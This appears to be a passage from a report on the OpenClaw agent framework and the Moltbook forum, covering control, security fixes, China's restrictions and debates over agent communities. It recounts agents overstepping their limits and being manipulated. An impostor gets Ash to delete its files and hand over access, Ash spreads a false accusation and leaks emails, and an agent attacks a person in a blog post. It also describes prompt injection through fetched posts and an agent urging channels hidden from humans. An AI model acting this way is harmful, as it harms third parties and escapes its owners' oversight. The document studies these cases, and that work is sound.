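| ClawHub | New installations of a skill from its registry | Installed copies and downloads from other sites |
| Moltbook | Posts, accounts and keys on its site | The agent's emails and posts elsewhere |
| State | Use in its own offices, and companies under its laws | Private installations and copies abroad |

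The owner has the most direct control. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, the agent Ash had named a researcher in a post without consent, and the researcher used this to demand one concession after another until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. Over an hour later the owner told Ash to stay, and it did so at once. But the owner has to be watching, and anyone who can impersonate the owner gets the same control. Another researcher took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat with Ash. Ash had detected the same trick in the original channel by checking the account's permanent ID, but in the new chat it deleted its memory and character files and handed over administrative access.

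Model providers can affect many agents at once. When researchers asked an agent running on Kimi about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an unknown error, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the provider. The question was harmless, but a provider could use the same power to block a known attack. However, providers can't see everything that matters. For example, they can't tell whether the owner or a stranger asked an agent to send an email unless the context makes that clear.

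OpenClaw's maintainers have repeatedly fixed security flaws in the software. In January 2026, outside researchers found that a malicious website could take control of an installation after a single click. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw shortly before it became public on 3 February. That version still had another flaw, which let programs on the same machine or local network control the agent's browser without logging in. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28485* lists this flaw for versions before 2026.2.12.

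OpenClaw has fixed one problem with messages between agents. According to an advisory on GitLab, it used to store a message from another session as if the user had written it, so the model could mistake it for the owner's instruction. OpenClaw now labels such messages.

OpenClaw 2.0's setup also stops if it would make the program accessible over a network without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. This mistake had been common, at least among installations reachable from the internet, where the same Mashable report put the share without authentication at 63%.

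OpenClaw's *Security* describes the current defaults. The Gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, with exceptions such as container images, which are open to the network by default and need a password. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent responds only in group chats that the owner has approved. The pairing code would probably have stopped the impostor's private chat with Ash, unless the owner had already approved that account.

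These defaults control who may talk to the agent, but they don't apply to everything it reads. A Moltbook post reaches the agent because the agent fetches it, so its author never needs a pairing code. Agents with the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services by default, so a successful injection can make the agent send messages elsewhere. SiliconANGLE reports that version 2.0 has stronger protection against prompt abuse but that owners still have to secure their own installations. OpenClaw's developers also warn that the access controls on the new shared sessions are not a security boundary.

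ClawHub and Moltbook can act faster than owners, but only on their own sites. When a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it to spread a false accusation against a person, Ash emailed its contacts within minutes. Moltbook had temporarily suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason, which kept the accusation off the forum but didn't stop the emails. ClawHub can hide a skill, but it doesn't control the fake installers on GitHub. ThaiCERT advises owners to turn off automatic updates for add-ons because an attacker could take over an update, but owners then have to install security fixes by hand.

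### China's restrictions

China went furthest in restricting OpenClaw. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several also had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones on the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

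The account of these notices relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Other measures were public. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance.

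Keeping agents off a bank's computers is an effective way to protect the bank's files, because the agents can't access them. But the notices, as reported, did not stop bank employees from running an agent at home, and they did not address messages between private agents. In February, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents that gives priority to identity, authorisation and security. Better proof of identity would make it harder to impersonate an agent's owner, but it wouldn't stop the agent from obeying a post by a stranger whose identity is known.

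### Does open code make agents safer?

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can find and repair flaws. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, includes a security analysis of OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. The researchers chose OpenClaw partly because companies often base their own closed agents on open projects. A public finding can therefore help those companies too, if they follow the original project's fixes.

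Public discussion also helps. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) studies security reports about OpenClaw, drawn from more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues. It analyses 162 of the posts and 180 of the issues closely, and groups 543 user suggestions for reducing the risks into seven strategies. It concludes that owners need several layers of defence because no single fix is enough. With a closed product, much of this material would have stayed in the company's own records.

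Openness, however, spreads responsibility over more people. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash erased its email setup. They consider the researcher who made the request, Ash itself, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the model provider. In an open ecosystem, the author of a skill or of an altered copy of the program may share the blame too. A company that supplies both the model and the framework can change the defaults for all its customers and is easier to hold to account. OpenClaw's maintainers can publish a fix, but they can't make anyone install it, and attackers can learn from a public fix what is wrong with older versions.

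Still, closed code would not have prevented most of the failures described here. Moltbook, a site run by a company, left its database exposed, and Ash gave away emails because a stranger asked for them. Nobody has compared how often open and closed agents cause harm under the same conditions. The case for openness is strong for flaws such as missing authentication, since outsiders found several and the maintainers fixed them quickly. It is weaker for prompt injection, because nobody can tell from OpenClaw's code whether a model will obey a hidden comment.

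## How do researchers and commentators interpret agent communities?

In Moltbook's first days, an agent called eudaemon_0 posted a call for encrypted channels where agents could talk without the site or any human reading their messages. Some people interpreted the post as machines beginning to organise themselves, some as a model repeating science fiction, and some as an owner advertising a product. A fourth group was more interested in having a public place to study such posts. By 6 February 2026, all four views had well-known supporters, and two prominent commentators had revised theirs.

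### An early machine society

On 30 January Karpathy called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. He wrote that agents were organising themselves and even discussing how to speak privately. By 31 January Elon Musk had called the site the "very early stages of the singularity". Fortune describes the singularity as the point when AI could surpass human intelligence.

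The screenshots Karpathy had quoted turned out to be fake, according to Platformer. By 2 February he was calling the site a "dumpster fire" and, as Futurism reports, advising people not to run the software on their computers. The press treated this as a retreat, but in the longer statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Welcome to Moltbook*, Karpathy conceded only that he might be overhyping what the site looked like that day, not large networks of autonomous agents in principle. Some 150,000 agents, each with its own tools and instructions, now shared one scratchpad, and he thought the consequences were very hard to predict.

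On 2 February, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a more careful case in *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026). He compared Moltbook to a Wright brothers demonstration because earlier experiments had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while this one involved tens of thousands. Chirper had already passed 45,000 accounts in 2023, so scale alone was not new. Moltbook was new because its agents had separate owners and could act outside the site. Clark spends most of the essay asking what would follow if agents could trade, hire people, or influence newcomers through old posts. These are good questions, but they are about sites that might come later.

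The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that for many questions it doesn't matter whether AIs really have goals, only whether they act as if they do. That is a sensible standard, but agents have to act to meet it. Tabarrok also wrote that the emerging superintelligence is a network, just as human intelligence grew when people became better connected. That would be true of Moltbook only if its agents made each other more capable, which nobody has shown.

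### Imitation of training data

Willison told the New York Times that "most of it is complete slop" in the 2 February article *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*. Willison said that one bot wonders whether it is conscious, and others reply with science-fiction scenarios from their training data. Willison's 30 January post, which called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, had already noted the "expected science fiction slop" alongside a lot of useful information. The Economist also suggested on 2 February that the agents might simply be mimicking the social media in their training data.

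The next day, Fortune (2026) explained the argument in more detail by comparing Moltbook with an earlier Facebook experiment in which bots drifted from English into a private language. Facebook's bots were still learning by trial and error, and the private language helped them negotiate efficiently, whereas the models on Moltbook have finished training. When one of them asks for a private channel, it is most likely imitating bots in science fiction and probably has no objective of its own.

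This explains well why many agents raise the same subject without any plot. Other evidence supports it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments resembled the others. He also recalls an Anthropic experiment in which one agent supervised another that ran a vending machine. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", with no forum or lobster theme to prompt them.

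But an agent can get an objective from its instructions even if its model has none. Eudaemon_0's post may have taken its theme from science fiction, but it also promoted an encryption app that the agent's owner had built. The agent later explained that its owner could read everything it wrote.

Agents may have learned the form of their posts from Reddit, but that doesn't determine whether a post describes something that happened. Models also learned to write code from human text, and the code still works. Willison quotes a post titled "TIL my human gave me hands", in Reddit's "today I learned" format. The agent reported that its owner had connected an Android phone, and that it had opened Google Maps and scrolled through TikTok. This seems to have happened, and the post linked to a setup guide that Willison found really useful. By contrast, an owner quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook* said that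 his agent had described a conversation with him that never happened, and he guessed that 90% of the site's anecdotes were false.

### Theatre directed by people

On 6 February MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "peak AI theater". The article, which Schneier on Security quoted in March, argues that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments. It calls even the bots' own posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because people create the accounts and supply the prompts. On 12 February Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter by critics of the AI industry, called everything about Moltbook hype. It pointed out that the homepage listed 1.5 million agents without mentioning that one person could register many.

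The newsletter is right about the count. People also posed as agents, although Li's timing data do not show how often. The puppetry argument is weaker, because writing an agent's instructions is not the same as deciding each of its acts. Every agent has an owner who set it up, so by the argument's standard no agent could be autonomous, whatever it did.

The prompts would be better evidence. Alexander searched X for them and found only four people or agents willing to talk about theirs. Most were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". With a prompt like that, the owner sets the aim, but the model's output may take the form of a religion, a manifesto or a complaint. The owner is then prompting the behaviour more than scripting it. This is compatible with the imitation argument, since the content can still come from the training data. But four prompts are far too few to show what was typical,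 and an owner who dictated posts word for word had little reason to admit it.

### Real causes and real effects

The technologist Perry Metzger compared Moltbook to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they expect to see. Alexander's second essay, *After The First Weekend*, published on 2 February, proposes avoiding this problem by setting aside what agents feel and examining whether their posts have real causes and real effects.

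Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is doing such work and complains more when the project goes badly. Suppose its owner then tells it the next day to make money, either by building another cryptocurrency site or by selling goods online. If the earlier frustration makes the agent more likely to sell goods, "annoyed" is a reasonable description of it, whether or not it feels anything.

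Alexander then imagines a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. If he plays the part so well that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, it no longer matters that he is acting. Moltbook's agents did not have effects on that scale. On 30 January, Alexander had found the site surprising and could not say whether the agents were imitating a social network or had one. Three days later his verdict was "not too real yet", because most projects involved only the agent that announced them.

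He did find a few possible exceptions. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product and post about it, and at least one agent seems to have been paid.

In another case, AI-Noon, an agent whose owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, commented on Moltbook in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 then took up the distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show) and mentioned it everywhere. Alexander guesses that the encryption app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, AI-Noon influenced eudaemon_0 for as long as the messages stayed in its context. This fits the idea that most agents on Moltbook have little influence on each other because they don't keep what they read.

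Alexander also named a test in advance, writing that even a small strike by agents would make Moltbook seem more real to him. An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed one for 1 March, when agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours, and two others had offered to join. Posts per day fell by almost half around that date, but this is weak evidence of a strike, because Moltbook had just issued a new checklist and an agent that switched models could keep posting. The owners' settings or the model providers' records would show whether any agent took part.

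Alexander attributes the fizzling out of so many projects to the models' limited time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. He put Claude Opus 4.5's at about four hours, which is enough to write a manifesto but not to build a religion. Because time horizons double every few months, he expected Moltbook to gradually become more real.

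The time horizon of the best models did grow, but the studies of Moltbook that run into the summer still describe short-lived agents and increasing repetition. These studies were not designed to test his explanation, and owners may have kept using older models. A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep a project going. With a timer and good notes, even a weak model could add a verse to a scripture every day for a year, so missing memory and bored owners may explain the abandoned projects just as well.

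### A field site, and what a society would need

Mowshowitz found most of Moltbook imitative and performative, but he still considered it a valuable experiment because the agents were talking in public, mostly in English, and were not yet capable enough to do much damage. He expected any harm to fall almost entirely on people who had chosen to run agents. That was too optimistic, since an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post for rejecting its code. Mowshowitz's main argument for the experiment still holds, because people can learn from such a site without agreeing on what agents are.

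Lee and colleagues also call Moltbook a valuable testbed and deny that it is a valid society. Their four criteria are stricter than they first appear:

- **Individual objectives** need not be unique. Traders who all want to maximise their own profit qualify, provided that each can pursue that aim against the others and against the system. The aim may also be the user's, so promoting an owner's app would count.
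- **Rules and governance** determine what agents may do and see, how disputes are resolved, and what happens to those who break the rules. Agents that meet on the open internet without any shared rules do not form a society.
- **Autonomy** means that the agents themselves make most of the decisions.
- **Scale and complexity** require a large population whose interactions last and change over time. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot that serves billions of people separately has no lasting relationships.

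The table summarises how they judge four kinds of system. A dash means that they give no clear verdict.

| System | Individual objectives | Rules and governance | Autonomy | Scale and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | No, the goals were cooperative | — | Yes | No |
| Naming game | Weak | — | Yes | Weak |
| Simulated markets | Yes | In some | Partial | No |
| Moltbook | Limited evidence | — | Limited evidence | Strong |

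Moltbook scores poorly on objectives and autonomy because outsiders rarely see the prompts behind the posts. "Limited evidence" therefore describes what researchers know, and owners' logs could change that assessment in either direction.

The "strong" rating for scale is generous. Lee and colleagues require both a large population and sustained interaction. Moltbook has many agents that post, comment and vote, but few answer each other or stay for long.

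Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn the criteria into settings they can vary, such as how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. Researchers could then test which setting produces a given pattern. But the settings can conflict, since very strict rules leave agents little autonomy.

### Human culture in the instruction files

In August 2026 the philosopher Holly Lewis offered a different answer to the imitation argument. Lewis accepts that agents draw on human culture, from training or from their owners' prompts, but argues that they also put it to practical use. The process goes roughly like this:

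1. An agent has a practical problem, such as whether to trust a skill or one of its own saved memories.
2. The model generates a solution from human tradition. One example is the chain of transmission in Islamic hadith scholarship, which records who passed on a saying of the Prophet and from whom they had it.
3. The agent writes the resulting rule into a file, or posts it where other agents can read it.
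4. The framework loads the file in a later session, and the rule affects what the agent does.

Agents also use the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose parts are all replaced, as a working model of how an agent stays the same from one session to the next. Lewis finds that agents tend to use such ideas as metaphors for engineering principles rather than as traditions to follow, so on this reading an agent that writes about *ikhlas* has not become a Muslim.

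Lewis calls the underlying capacity autoreflection. An autoreflective system treats itself as part of an environment that acts on it, describes some of its own design or limits, draws conclusions about its state from that description, acts on those conclusions, and takes in the results. A bot that Lewis created in 2024 on an app called Butterflies did not meet this definition. It announced plans to destroy cities with malicious code, but it was only imitating science fiction. When Lewis pointed out that it couldn't write even a one-line program, it did not treat this as evidence about itself.

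The last part of the definition matters most and is the hardest to check. A post can show that an agent describes its memory accurately and draws a sensible conclusion, but not that the agent then changed a file or that the change affected its later work. Language models can also write convincingly about habits they don't have, and an owner may have written the rule. To confirm the loop, researchers would need copies of the file from before and after the change, and a record of what the agent did next.

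### Does a weak result on one forum generalise?

The weak signs of community on Moltbook could have many causes. Many of the agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and some owners had sent their agents there for fun. The early checklist did not tell agents to look for replies. Perhaps most importantly, the agents had no common task, so they had little reason to use what other agents told them. A forum that differed in any of these ways might produce more contact.

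Results from other settings differ from those on Moltbook. Small groups of agents in the naming game reliably agreed on a convention. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of agents sharing a task inside a closed laboratory had coordinated. A lack of coordination on Moltbook therefore wouldn't mean that language-model agents are unable to coordinate, but strangers' agents on a public site may still not do so, despite the laboratory results.

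Levels of reciprocity and activity depend on a site's feed and checklist, so another forum could easily have very different figures. The agents' tendency to talk about existence probably generalises better, at least for Claude, since it also appeared in Anthropic's vending-machine experiment. The risk of prompt injection probably does too, because any site that delivers strangers' posts to a model creates it.

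### Coordination is not consciousness

None of these data show whether agents are conscious. A model trained on human writing would probably post about its inner life whether or not it was conscious. Asking the agents doesn't help either. When Alexander asked his own agent whether its comments were genuine or imitation, it said they were a mixture but it wasn't sure of the proportions. He noted that we don't know how to interpret that answer.

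Evidence about coordination doesn't settle whether agents are conscious. Traffic lights coordinate along a street, and nobody takes this as a sign that they have experiences. A conscious agent could also ignore every comment it received, as many people on forums do.
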